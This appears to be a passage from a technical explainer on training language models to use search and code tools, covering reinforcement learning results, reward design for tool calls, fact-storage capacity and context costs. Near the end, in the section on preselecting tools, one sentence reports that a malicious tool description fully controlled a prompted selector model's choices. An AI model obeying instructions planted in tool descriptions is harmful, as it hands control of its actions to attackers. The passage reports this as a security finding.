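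The reward doesn't mention searching. But when a search leads to the right answer and a guess doesn't, the attempt with the search earns more, so training makes both the decision to search and the wording of the query more likely. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on two question sets, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to search. Over those two sets and five others, the average accuracy was:

| Method | Accuracy |
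|---|---|
| Answering directly | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| One automatic search before answering | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

Jin and colleagues report that Search-R1 scored 41% higher than automatic search. However, Search-R1 started from the base model, scoring 43.1%, while automatic search used the instruction-tuned version. When Search-R1 also started from the instruction-tuned version, it scored 38.5%, an improvement of about 27% over automatic search.

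Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a similar loop in *ReTool* to teach Qwen2.5 32B to write and run Python code. They replaced the manual calculations in written solutions to mathematics problems with code and its output, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. The model received error messages as well as results, so it could repair code that failed. The table gives the results on AIME.

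| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning without code, 1,080 steps | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Examples with code only | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning with code, 400 steps | 67.0% | 49.3% |

Most of the gain came from the reinforcement learning, since training on the examples alone did no better than training without code. Answers shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, as short programs replaced long written calculations. By the end of training, about 98% of answers contained code.

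### Why training skips the tool's output

During such training, an attempt contains both text from the model and text from the tool. Leaving out some technical details, training tries to increase

sum over tokens of I × A × log(probability of the token)

A is positive when the attempt did better than expected and negative when it did worse. I is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens the program inserted, a technique called *loss masking*.

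Without the mask, rewarding a correct answer would also raise the probability of every word in the retrieved passages, which the model didn't write. Training would then partly teach the model to write encyclopedia text, or even imitation search results, instead of better queries. With the mask, the passages still affect what the model writes next, and training adjusts the probabilities of those later tokens. When Jin and colleagues removed the mask, average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.3%, which erased most of the lead over automatic search.

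*R-Search* (2025) has the model write down the relevant evidence after each search. It masks the retrieved documents but not this evidence, because the model wrote the evidence itself. The model can therefore learn from the reward to select useful facts.

### Getting the model to try a tool

Reinforcement learning can't make tool calls more likely if the model never makes any, just as it can't reward abstentions that never occur. ReTool solved this by fine-tuning the model on examples before reinforcement learning. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the examples in the prompt instead. During reinforcement learning, the prompt contained three worked examples at first, then two, then none. This required only three examples in total, whereas fine-tuning would have needed thousands.

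Their reward was 0.8 times the accuracy score plus 0.2 times the format score. An attempt without a search lost 0.1 from its format score, which lowered the total reward by 0.02. This gave the model a small incentive to search even for things it already knew.

With this training, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 49.1% on five question sets, compared with 38.2% for Search-R1. The comparison favours the new method, because Ye and colleagues describe using live Google results, while the Search-R1 scores are identical to those Jin and colleagues obtained with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For an 8B model, Ye and colleagues also report mathematics scores about the same as ReTool's, but the ReTool scores they list match Feng and colleagues' results for a 32B model.

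When Ye and colleagues added a one-example stage to the schedule, between the stages with two examples and none, accuracy on TriviaQA dropped from 75.4% to 20.8%. The model had learned to stop searching too early.

### Rewarding the outcome or each call

Feng and colleagues deliberately rewarded only the final answer. If they had also rewarded code that runs, a model could have earned that reward by writing pointless programs. Rewarding only the answer also lets the model discover strategies that the developers didn't think of.

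A weakness of outcome rewards is that they credit every call in a successful attempt, including calls that did nothing. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B with an outcome reward and found that calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. For each problem, they also found the largest number of calls the model had used in any correct solution before reinforcement learning. The average of these maximums was below the trained model's 6.8 calls.

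Outcome rewards don't always have this effect. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that calls on a number puzzle rose from just below one per attempt to about one, while accuracy improved. An image model in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stayed near one call per question when it was rewarded only for accuracy. The model made three to five calls if an earlier training stage had rewarded proper tool use, and it continued to do so after that reward ended. Outcome rewards therefore seem to amplify the model's existing habits, as long as those habits lead to correct answers.

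Developers can instead judge calls individually. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a judge model to assess whether each call was necessary, given the question, the tool and the input. The model being trained loses 0.5 points for each unnecessary call, half the value of a correct answer. Necessary calls earn no bonus, so the model can't gain by making more of them.

But the judge considers a call necessary if "a competent model" couldn't answer without it, and the model in training may be able to answer more or fewer questions than that. A model that can reliably give Kalai's birthday, for example, doesn't need to search for it. *ToolVision* (2026) therefore measures necessity for the model being trained, by counting how often it answers each question correctly with a call and without one before reinforcement learning. The reward later favours calls only on questions that need them, and a penalty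 discourages excessive calls on all questions. The counts of correct answers can become outdated as the model learns, as can the labels in refusal training.

### When a call is worth its cost

Zeng and colleagues state the decision as an inequality. A call is worthwhile if

P(right with tool) − P(right from memory) > extra cost of the call ÷ value of a right answer

If memory is right 70% of the time and search 90%, the left side is 0.20. A search is then worthwhile only if any money, waiting time and computation it uses add up to less than a fifth of the value of a correct answer. According to the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), this total also grows over a long task, because the model must process each step's output again in later steps.

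Searching can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering it on some questions. Suppose a model answering from memory is right on 95% of 60 questions and 32.5% of another 40, which gives 70 correct answers out of 100. If it is right 90% of the time on both groups when it searches, searching for every question gives 90 correct answers. Searching only for the 40 difficult questions gives 57 + 36 = 93, with fewer than half the searches. Selective searching can therefore improve accuracy as well as save money, but only if the model can tell the two groups apart. Xie and colleagues' method of retrieving documents only when confidence was low relies on the same effect.

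A penalty for errors changes when the model should search. Under the three-way reward with r = 0, answering from memory with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.40 on average. Searching, with a 90% chance, earns 0.80 minus the deduction for the search, so the model should now search if that deduction is less than 0.40. If the chances are 30% from memory and 60% with a search, the averages are −0.40 and 0.20 minus the deduction. The model should then search if the deduction is less than 0.20, and otherwise say that it doesn't know rather than answer from memory.

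If the reward depends only on the outcome, with no penalty for tool calls, even a gain of 0.01 percentage points in accuracy justifies a call. Underestimating its own knowledge can also make a model call tools too often. If the model in the first example thinks its memory is right only 40% of the time, it will accept a penalty of up to 0.50 for a search that is worth 0.20.

### Needless and missing calls

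Zeng and colleagues tested 16 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with and without Python. For each model, they called a problem easy if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without Python, and hard otherwise. The table gives average accuracy and the number of Python calls per problem.

| Models | Easy, no tool | Easy, with tool | Calls | Hard, no tool | Hard, with tool | Calls |
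|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models, including GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4% | 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Four trained to use tools by reinforcement learning | 93.2% | 89.9% | 1.42 | 18.3% | 29.1% | 1.57 |
| Six other open models | 95.8% | 81.3% | 0.86 | 14.1% | 15.6% | 0.93 |

The models called the tool almost as often on easy problems as on hard ones. Access to the tool helped on hard problems and hurt on easy ones, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the harm to the distraction of extra text. The true effects are probably smaller, because the researchers seem to have used the same eight attempts both to sort the problems by difficulty and to measure scores without the tool. Chance would therefore raise those scores on the easy problems and lower them on the hard ones.

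Models also call tools that can't help. When none of the available tools was relevant to the request, leading models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time, and open models 62.5%.

Missing calls do more direct harm, because the model gives a wrong answer that a tool might have corrected. Qwen3 8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, yet often made none on problems it almost never solved. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examined 370 image questions that a model failed without a zoom tool and still failed with it after training. The model never used the tool on 271 of them, and on the other 99 it used the tool but often zoomed in on the wrong area or made poor use of what it saw. Training had mostly stopped the tool from causing errors on questions the model could already answer.

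### Charging for calls

Zeng and colleagues continued training their models with a small penalty for tool calls. A correct answer earned 1 point minus 0.05 per call, and a wrong answer earned −1. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of calls in brackets.

| Test | 7B, outcome only | 7B, with charge | 32B, outcome only | 32B, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3% (2.2) | 92.4% (0.3) | 94.1% (0.5) | 94.9% (0.1) |
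| AIME 2024 | 40.0% (4.5) | 35.8% (2.3) | 56.9% (3.2) | 59.2% (1.5) |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% (8.6) | 24.2% (2.5) | 54.7% (4.1) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Averaged over the three tests, the 7B model made two thirds fewer calls and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. Its largest loss was four points on AIME 2024, but that is little more than one of the 30 problems. On the easy problems, almost all the calls were unnecessary.

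The penalty for each tool call is small. If memory is right 70% of the time and the tool 90%, the model still scores higher on average by using the tool, even with eight calls. But when every attempt in a group is right, GRPO cancels out the size of the penalty, as it can with a penalty for errors. If two of four correct attempts use no calls and the other two use two calls each, the first two each score +1 and the others −1, whether the penalty is 0.05 or 0.5 per call. Even a small penalty can therefore strongly discourage calls on easy questions. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the difference in correctness dominates the scores.

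Zeng and colleagues also tried to teach models the limits of their knowledge, using direct preference optimization. For the same GSM8K problem, they paired a correct solution that used at most one tool call with a solution that used many, and trained the model to prefer the one with fewer calls. After training, a 32B ReTool model made 82.8% fewer calls and its average accuracy rose by about 3 points. Qwen3 8B made 22.7% fewer calls and gained about 1 point.

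The results for Qwen3 8B were mixed, however. On AIME 2024 its accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.3%, while on AIME 2025 it rose from 26.7% to 33.3% and the model made slightly more calls. The training pairs reward solving school problems with few calls, so a model can learn to call less in general without learning which problems are too hard for it. All these experiments used Python for mathematics, and the results may differ for search, where a model can't work out a missing fact by reasoning longer.

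A flat penalty on tool calls may also suppress them before the model has learned to use them well. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applied the penalty mainly to easier questions. It also added attempts without tools to every group of attempts, so that training could compare answers from memory with answers that used a tool. Across nine sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made 18 to 25% fewer calls and had average scores 7 to 10% higher than after ordinary GRPO.

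In *$R^2$* (2026), an image model trained with a similar method made 12% fewer tool calls than one trained with ordinary GRPO, at almost the same accuracy (68.1% against 68.0%). Average accuracy is weak evidence of whether the model skipped the right calls, because the tool helped or harmed on at most about 15% of the questions in each of the seven test sets. The model could answer many of the other questions with or without the tool.

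## What tools save in parameters and computation

Tool calls take time and computation, but they can save a model from storing a fact or writing out a long calculation. The number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas a model has to learn how to look facts up only once. A single call to a program can replace many written steps, each of which could introduce an error. Researchers have proved versions of both arguments, but the proofs leave out most of the time and computation that tool calls require.

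### Why stored facts need parameters

In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne", "birthplace" and "Germany". A dataset gives one value for every combination of name and attribute. They ask how many parameters a model needs to be able to recall any such dataset perfectly, given the right parameter values.

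Their proof counts possibilities. If a model has P parameters of b bits each, its parameters can take at most 2^(bP) different settings. Each setting produces one set of answers, so there must be at least as many settings as possible datasets. This gives

P ≥ (number of names ÷ b) × (sum over attributes of log₂(number of possible values))

The experiments used 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers are 2.8, 14.0, 7.7 and 6.6, so the four facts about each person take up about 31.2 bits, or 7.8 bits per fact. Storing facts about twice as many people requires twice as many parameters, and no training method can avoid this limit.

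The formula assumes that any combination of values is possible. When Houliston and colleagues made members of a family more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters. But *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models store related facts in less space only in special cases, such as when the facts have the same direction and structure. A model may therefore have to store a person's mother and that mother's child as separate facts.

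### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that they could hold about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, much less than the theoretical maximum. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold 2 billion bits, or 40 million facts of 50 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

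To reach 2 bits per parameter, each fact had to appear about 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit. Compressing a fully trained model to 4 bits per parameter reduced its capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training data, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token, much like putting a website's name at the top of each page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

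Other measurements of storage capacity differ. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found about 3.6 bits per parameter using random data, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 in its own experiments. At these rates, a billion parameters could hold from 16 million to 72 million facts of 50 bits each.

Factual recall in released models similarly depends on size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on up to 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure. Across 93 open models, size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. It would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if recall had improved as fast as reasoning. Better training therefore seems to give a small model more reasoning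 ability, but not more factual knowledge. However, Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes recall look more dependent on size than it is.

A model with enough parameters to store a fact may still not learn it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references depends on both the model's size and how well its training data covers the topic. If Kalai's birthday appears only once in the training text, even a very large model may not learn it, but a database can return it from a single copy.

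### Learning one procedure for every fact

Houliston and colleagues prove that a model with a database can recall any number of facts without more parameters. To answer "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", their model works as follows:

1. It recognises from the wording that the question asks for a birthplace.
2. It writes the start of a query, "FIND birthplace FOR".
3. It copies the name from the question.
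4. The database returns "Germany", and the model copies this into its answer.

Eight layers of an ordinary language model are enough for this. The number of parameters depends on how many attributes the model has to recognise, but not on how many names or values the database holds. The facts still take up storage outside the model, but adding one requires no training. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. It also assumes fixed question wordings and a database that returns the right value.

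Houliston and colleagues trained very small models, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters. Without a database, a model needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact to reach 95% recall. Each fact contained 7.8 bits, so these models stored about 1 bit per parameter. With a database, the number of parameters needed stopped growing at around 1,000 facts.

When trained on fewer than 1,000 facts, the models memorised them even though they could have looked them up. On new databases, they did worse than a program that gave the same answer to every question. With more facts, they learned to write queries that also worked on databases they had never seen. To learn a general procedure, a model therefore needs sufficiently varied training data as well as access to a tool.

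### Adding facts to a trained model

Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned six released models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on 500 to 50,000 invented facts. They tracked the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Memorising the facts lowered these scores, especially in the smaller models, and even the larger ones declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Models that learned to use the database kept almost all of their ability, and they learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps.

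Houliston and colleagues attribute the damage to limited capacity, which forces new facts to overwrite old knowledge, but interference is a more likely cause. 50,000 of their facts amount to only about 390,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 0.14% of what the smallest of the six models could hold, so even a full model would have to lose very little old knowledge to make room. Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts corrupt similar old ones, and they prevented most of this with self-distillation. Houliston's experiment is therefore better evidence against ordinary fine-tuning on new facts than against storing facts in parameters at all.

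Training a model to use tools can also make it lose other abilities. Houliston and colleagues found the training slightly unstable and had to stop it early to prevent this. In *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024), models trained on a series of tasks learned each task more accurately with tools than without, but forgot more of the earlier ones.

### Pretraining a model to look facts up

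A model trained to look facts up from the start may never need to memorise most of them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried this with a 3-billion-token collection of Wikipedia text:

1. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark the rest.
2. A program stored the marked facts in a database, 54.6 million in all.
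3. In the training text, a lookup and its result appeared before each fact. "Napoleon was born on", for example, led to a lookup of his birth date.
4. The new model learned to predict the text and the lookups, but training skipped the results, as it skips tool output in Search-R1.

The table compares a 382-million-parameter model trained this way to one trained on the same text without lookups and to Llama-2 7B, which is about 18 times as large. The biographies column gives the share of claims that are supported (FActScore), and PopQA consists of questions about obscure subjects.

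| Model | Biographies | Completing facts (T-REx) | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 382M, no lookups | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| 382M, with lookups | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| 382M, lookups switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% | not reported |
| Llama-2 7B | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

The small model nearly matched Llama-2 7B on two tests and beat it on the third. This comparison favours the small model, because Llama-2 had no database, while the small model's came from Wikipedia, which also supplied material for the tests. The small model's improvement over the 382M model without lookups is better evidence that lookups help. Memorising 54.6 million facts of 50 bits each would take about 1.4 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, more than three times as many as the model has.

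Even with the database, about two thirds of the claims in the model's biographies had no support. Zhao and colleagues note that the database contains errors and that its approximate matching can return the wrong entry. Without the database, the model completed fewer facts than the model that never had lookups, so users would notice a database outage.

Storing facts outside the model also makes them easier to correct. If the database contains a misprinted birthday, someone can fix the entry without retraining the model. The software also rejects weak matches, so the model can treat a failed lookup as a signal to abstain.

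### One multiplication, two ways

A calculation uses up tokens rather than storage. To multiply 4,738 by 6,295 in writing, a model can break the second number into parts:

- 4,738 × 5 = 23,690
- 4,738 × 90 = 426,420
- 4,738 × 200 = 947,600
- 4,738 × 6,000 = 28,428,000

Adding these gives 29,825,710. The four lines involve 16 single-digit multiplications, plus carrying and adding. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers would involve 400. If the model gets each single-digit multiplication right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 right 98% of the time, but all 400 right only 67% of the time. An error in one line usually makes the final answer wrong, and nothing in the text shows where it happened.

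With a Python tool, the model writes `print(4738 * 6295)` and receives 29825710. It still has to choose the right operation and copy both numbers correctly, but the work of copying grows in proportion to the number of digits, while the work of long multiplication grows with the square of that number.

*T1* (2025) proves that a model with a tool for checking sums doesn't have to memorise a table of them. The tool saves less memory if the model has learned a general method of addition, since a method takes up less room than a table.

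In 2022, groups led by Luyu Gao and Wenhu Chen extended the idea from single calculations to whole solutions. In *program-aided reasoning*, the model turns a question into a program that other software runs, so the model has to interpret the problem but not do the arithmetic. ReTool later built on this approach with reinforcement learning.

### Solutions that don't fit in a token budget

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that tools let a model reach some solutions it could not reach through text alone. They build on a theorem that reinforcement learning cannot find a solution to which the original model assigns zero probability.

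Their first proof uses a problem that requires the output of a function whose results look random. A model without access to the function can only guess, and its chance of guessing an m-bit result is 2^(−m), or about one in a million for 20 bits. A model that can call the function gets the result every time. The tool's advantage here comes from supplying missing information, which no amount of reasoning could produce, just as none could produce Kalai's birthday.

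The second proof shows that for any token budget, some version of the problem is too long to work through in writing but still easy to write as a program. For example, checking every number up to 10 million in writing takes at least 10 million tokens, while a program that checks them in a loop takes a few dozen.

This proof compares methods, so a model may still be able to reach the same answer another way without a tool. It can't add the numbers from 1 to 10 million one by one in writing, but it can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. Programs can also be long. Lin and Xu give the example of solving 1,000 equations with one command, but the equations have a million coefficients. One command is enough only if these are already in a file. Otherwise, the model has to type them all into the program.

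In Lin and Xu's experiments on competition mathematics, a model with Python solved more problems within a given number of attempts than one without it. They report the same result for problems that depend more on insight than on calculation.

### What a tool costs even when unused

Both of Lin and Xu's proofs assume that a model with a tool can do everything it could do without one, simply by not calling it. This is true of what the model could possibly write, but having a tool can change what it is likely to write. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, gave three models the difficult mathematics problems in BeyondAIME, with and without Python:

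| Model | Accuracy without Python | Accuracy with Python | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 54.3% | 50.3% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 66.0% | 58.0% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 51.3% | 39.5% | 1.38 |

The 30B Thinking model lost 8 percentage points although it made almost no tool calls. Cheng and colleagues conclude that offering the tool disrupts the model's reasoning.

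Training a model to use tools can also make it worse at working without them. Fine-tuning the 4B model only on solutions that used Python lowered its accuracy without Python from 54.3% to 34.1%. It often wrote programs anyway, made up their output and ran out of tokens. Adding solutions without code to the training data raised this accuracy to 49.0%. Houliston and colleagues saw much less damage, perhaps because a model can learn a fixed query format without changing how it reasons.

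Tool use shortened answers in ReTool, but it can also lengthen them. A 4B model used about 15,300 tokens per BeyondAIME problem before it was trained to imitate other models' tool use. After imitating a model that made many short calls, it used 37,200 tokens and 29 calls per problem. After imitating one that wrote long programs, it used 68,300 tokens but only 1.2 calls. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of total computation. It matters more for waiting time, since 29 calls of half a second each would add about 15 seconds.

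### When a call is worth making

An older comparison shows how much the benefit depends on the task. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, collected these figures for Toolformer:

| Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens per test question |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | +30.4 | 421 |
| Completing facts | +14.7 | 269 |
| Dates and times | +13.0 | 202 |
| Question answering | +5.8 | 189 |
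| Questions in other languages | −0.2 | 274 |

The original table labels the token counts as millions, but the text treats them as tokens per question, which is much more plausible. The calculator helped most because language models are bad at exact arithmetic. The translation tool was itself a language model, so it added little to what Toolformer could already do.

Tools can also fail. A website may be unavailable, or give different results on different days. The more calls a solution needs, the more likely one of them is to fail, although a model that receives an error message can try again.

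A tool that works perfectly can still give a wrong answer if the model sets up the problem incorrectly. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, Qwen3 30B Thinking worked through a counting problem in writing and got 75.625, which can't be a count. It then wrote a program based on the same mistaken assumptions. The program hid the mistake by rounding the result down to 75, and the model gave that as its answer instead of the correct 88.

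A model also needs knowledge to look up a fact. Houliston and colleagues' questions always contain the name that the model has to look up, but a user's question may leave it out. If a user asks when the first author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* was born, the model first has to know or find out that the author is Kalai.

Storing a fact that comes up often can take less computation than looking it up. In a model that uses all its parameters for every token, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations per token. At 2 bits per parameter, a 50-bit fact occupies 25 parameters and so adds about 50 operations to every token. In a model with a billion parameters, a lookup that adds 100 tokens takes about 200 billion operations. Looking the fact up saves computation only if the model needs it less than once every 4 billion tokens, or about once in 10 million answers of 400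 tokens. This estimate leaves out the computation used for training and for running the database, but it suggests that a model should remember the birthdays of famous people and look up those of less famous people, such as Kalai.

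## How tools save and consume context

Tool calls use up context as well as computation. A lookup might add 100 tokens, which stay in the model's input for the rest of the task unless software removes them. The descriptions of the available tools also take up context, even before the user has asked anything. But a tool can also save context, for example by returning one fact from a database far too large to fit in the context window.

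### Why context is scarce

At each step of a task, the model processes the text from all earlier steps again. If each of 20 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the input grows from 2,000 tokens at the first step to 40,000 at the last, for a total of 420,000 over the task. Providers can store and reuse much of this work and charge less for repeated text, but the text still takes up room in the context window. Each token the model writes also depends on all the earlier ones, so writing gets slower as the input grows.

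Accuracy can fall well before the context window is full. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested GPT-5, which had a 272,000-token window, on inputs of different lengths. The model could still find a single phrase in a long unrelated text. On OOLONG, where the answer depends on almost every line, it scored 44% at 131,000 tokens. On a variant where the answer depends on almost every pair of lines, it scored 0.1% at 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and sooner on harder tasks, so how much of its window a model can use depends on the task.

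Irrelevant tool descriptions seem to do less damage. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Raising the number of tool descriptions in the prompt to 128, most of them irrelevant, lowered accuracy with ordinary tool calls by 2.3% on average, though this result comes from only 31 requests.

### Filtering a table before reading it

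Suppose a user asks about five orders in a table of 10,000 rows, and each row takes 20 tokens. Reading the whole table takes 200,000 tokens, almost three quarters of GPT-5's window. If the model instead writes a program that returns only the matching rows, it reads 100 tokens of results and uses perhaps another 100 for the program. If these tokens stay in context for ten more steps, the full table adds 2 million tokens of input and the filtered version about 2,000.

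The filter can also remove rows the model needs. If the user wants unpaid orders and the program searches for "unpaid", it drops any row marked "overdue", and the five remaining rows don't reveal the mistake. A model that read the whole table might notice the second label, though GPT-5's results on OOLONG suggest it might also miscount.

Tool descriptions can take up far more context than the filtered rows. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of 58 tools for five services, including GitHub and Slack. Their descriptions take about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 per tool.

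### Loading tool descriptions on demand

With on-demand loading, the prompt at first describes only a search tool. The model searches for "github", for example, and the software adds the descriptions of the matching tools. Anthropic reports that, in an example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on an internal test with many tools rose from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic describes no special training for this. Tzolov (2025) reports in *Smart Tool Selection* that a version for Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, used 34 to 64% fewer tokens. Both sets of figures come from the products' developers.

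The model can miss a tool if it searches for the wrong words. Searching also adds a step, so Anthropic considers it less useful when there are fewer than ten tools or when every session uses every tool. Patel and colleagues tested a cruder method, in which models had to look for tools among files. With 128 tools, its accuracy fell by 32 percentage points.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) provides an independent test. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Rai simulated 12 workplace services with 42 tools and gave three open models 119 tasks each. In some versions, a small model that Rai had fine-tuned to select tools first picked about three per task. The table shows the average tokens per task, with the share of tasks completed in brackets.

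| Method | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls, all tools described | 26,602 (85.7%) | 16,779 (86.6%) | 74,608 (36.1%) |
| Direct calls, tools preselected | 15,099 (82.4%) | 10,439 (86.6%) | 35,547 (56.3%) |
| Calls from code, model searches for tools | 4,362 (99.2%) | 5,112 (89.1%) | 7,553 (55.5%) |
| Calls from code, tools preselected | 5,703 (98.3%) | 3,921 (93.3%) | 9,867 (67.2%) |

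With direct calls, preselecting tools saved 38 to 52% of the tokens, but only Nemotron completed more tasks. The selector left out a necessary tool in 3 of the 119 tasks and took about 1.6 seconds per decision. Selection also creates a security risk. When Rai used an ordinary prompted model as the selector, a malicious tool description could fully control its choices.

### Calling tools from code

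An ordinary tool call returns its whole result to the model, even if the model only has to pass it on. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) describes a model that copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into a customer record. The transcript goes through the model twice, first as a result and then as the input to the next call, and this could add 50,000 tokens. If the model writes a program that makes both calls, the transcript never enters its context.

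In the same post, Anthropic gives an illustrative example in which token use drops from 150,000 to 2,000, or by 98.7%. That saving depends on loading only the tool descriptions that the task needs. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, calling tools from code saved much less, reducing average use from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, or by 37%.

In Rai's experiment, models used 70 to 90% fewer tokens when they called tools through code than when they called them directly, but the models using code also searched for tools instead of reading all 42 descriptions. Comparing the two methods with preselected tools gives a better estimate of the savings from code alone: 62 to 72%. The models also completed more tasks with code, although Gemma's gain over plain direct calls was small and could be due to chance.

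When a model writes a program that uses a tool's result, it has to name the result's fields before seeing them. Rai therefore added notes on what each tool returns. Without these notes, Gemma's success rate with code fell from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron's from 55.5% to 16.0%, leaving both below their rates with direct calls. Qwen's rate hardly changed. Using code has two other drawbacks: the model doesn't see intermediate results, so it may miss something unexpected in them, and developers need a secure environment to run the programs in.

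Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, ran a larger test with commercial models, using 174 tasks from a simulated software company and 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. They compared direct calls, code that could use only a fixed set of tools, and a shell, where the model can run any command. The table shows tokens per task in thousands, with the score in brackets.

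| Tasks and model | Direct calls | Fixed tools from code | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, Opus 4.8 | 945 (44.9%) | 406 (52.9%) | 264 (69.4%) |
| Software company, GPT-5.5 | 465 (45.3%) | 242 (45.1%) | 377 (67.1%) |
| Professional work, Opus 4.8 | 397 (41.1%) | 337 (40.1%) | 215 (48.5%) |
| Professional work, GPT-5.5 | 328 (39.8%) | 256 (37.8%) | 176 (44.6%) |

Calling the fixed tools from code used 15 to 57% fewer tokens than calling them directly, but improved the score in only one of the four cases. It also reduced cost by less than it reduced token use. For GPT-5.5 on the software company tasks, tokens fell by 48% and the estimated cost by 18%, partly because many of the saved tokens were repeated text, which is cheap.

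The shell had the highest score in every case. Mak and colleagues point out that developers already train leading models to use a shell. The researchers also had to build the software company's 60 fixed tools, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. They recommend a shell only where developers can isolate it from other systems, because it allows any command. In *Code execution with MCP*, a comment on Anthropic's post, Willison (2025) also prefers command-line programs to MCP for coding agents.

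Older models can be bad at writing these programs. Patel and colleagues found that 11 of their 14 models were at least as accurate with code as with direct calls. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, were 20 to 27 percentage points less accurate with code because they wrote the symbol for a line break instead of an actual line break, which crashed the programs. All three studies used released models without further training.

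### Clearing and summarising old text

Software can also remove text that the model has already used. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that systems such as Claude Code and Codex clear or compress old tool results, and summarise early parts of a conversation when the window fills up. Once a model has found Kalai's birthday, it may no longer need the search results. But if the software has cleared them and the user asks which page gave the date, the model has to search again.

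A summary keeps some of the information, but whoever writes it has to guess which details will matter. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a smaller model repeatedly summarised the input for GPT-5. This let GPT-5 correctly answer 70.5% of questions about collections of 1,000 documents, which were far too long for its context window. On OOLONG, where almost every line matters, summaries raised its score only from 44% to 46%.

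Huang and colleagues, who work at MIT and IBM, tested whether a model needs its own earlier replies. They took real conversations from two public collections and had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the user's later messages. GPT-5 then compared each answer with one written from the full conversation. The models saw one of four shorter versions:

- *A one-sentence summary of each earlier reply, plus the user's messages*: answers were often better than with the full conversation.
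- *Only the previous message and reply*: answers were often about as good.
- *Only the user's messages*: quality was slightly lower.
- *Only the current message*: quality was much lower.

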